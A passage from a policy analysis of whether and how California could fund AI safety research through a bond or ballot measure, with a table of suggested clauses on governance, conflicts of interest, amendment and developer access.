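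Finding independent experts would be difficult too. CPRIT avoided local ties by recruiting reviewers from other states, but this would help less in AI. A reviewer in Boston may own shares in a California developer, have a former student there, or hope to work there. California could find enough people without such ties to fill a board, but perhaps not enough to review hundreds of specialized applications. It would have to rely more on disclosure and strict recusal.

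Another weakness is that once a measure's text is final, voters can only accept or reject it. MultiState pointed out that wording drafted for the chatbot measure in 2025 would not have become law until 2027. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote an earlier chatbot law, objected that putting such rules in the constitution would make them too hard to update.

Sponsors can reduce this problem through the amendment clause. Common Sense Media's original measure would have let legislators amend it by a simple majority with the governor's signature, while OpenAI's required two-thirds and CIRM's founding law required 70 percent. Easy amendment lets legislators weaken a measure as well as improve it, so the clause should set separate rules for changing the funding and the research topics.

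### How feasible it is

A $1 billion AI safety bond looks legally possible in California, and the yearly payments would be small for a state that already spends about $6 billion a year repaying bonds. Winning the vote looks considerably harder, because it would take a sponsor willing to spend tens of millions of dollars on a cause that, unlike medical research, has no patients, and the program might not pay its first grant until 2030.

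Long-term borrowing also suits only part of the work. If supporters want $10 million or $20 million a year, they would do better to ask the legislature and copy Maryland's practice of setting aside the full cost of each grant. If the SB 895 bond passes, they should also ask its council to name AI safety as a priority. A ballot measure makes more sense for a program of $100 million a year. A charge on developers would then be a better main source of money than bonds, despite the greater risk of a lawsuit and a hostile campaign. This judgment would change if a state legislature proved willing to fund the field generously for several budgets in a row.

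### Clauses a draft would need

The following clauses adapt lessons from the medical institutes. No state has tried them for AI, and the specific numbers are suggestions.

| Subject | Possible clause | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Define the field by its aims, such as testing, understanding and controlling AI systems. Require the board to review its priorities every two years. | Topics that go out of date before the first grant |
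| Amendments | Let a simple majority of legislators add oversight or raise staff limits. Require two-thirds to change the purpose, and a public vote to move the money elsewhere. | Rules that protect mistakes as well as research |
| Source of money | Use a charge on California sales for salaries and computing. Allow long-term bonds only for buildings and training. | Debt that outlasts what it bought |
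| Starting up | Provide a loan of about one year's budget, and have the state ask a court to validate any bonds immediately. | Years without money during a lawsuit |
| Board | Give a majority of seats to people with no job, shares or grants from AI companies or likely recipients. Bar members from leading applications for two years after they leave. | Board members who shape competitions that benefit their employers |
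| Review | Require outside scientific review of every award, with no exemption for companies. Publish reviewers' financial ties. | Awards without review, and hidden industry links |
| Companies | Give no grant to a large developer unless it lets independent researchers study the relevant models. | Public money for private research that nobody can check |
| Publication | Require open publication, but allow a short delay when a finding could help someone cause harm. | Conflict between openness and security |
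| Recipients | Choose them all by competition. | A measure written around one institute |
| Evaluation | Keep the scores of rejected applications and follow what happens to those projects. | No way to tell what the grants caused |

The clause on companies has the least support in the track record of the medical research institutes. It would work only if developers wanted the state's money, and the largest may not need it. A legislature could require access by law, but then the measure would regulate companies and face the legal risks that a simple grant program avoids.
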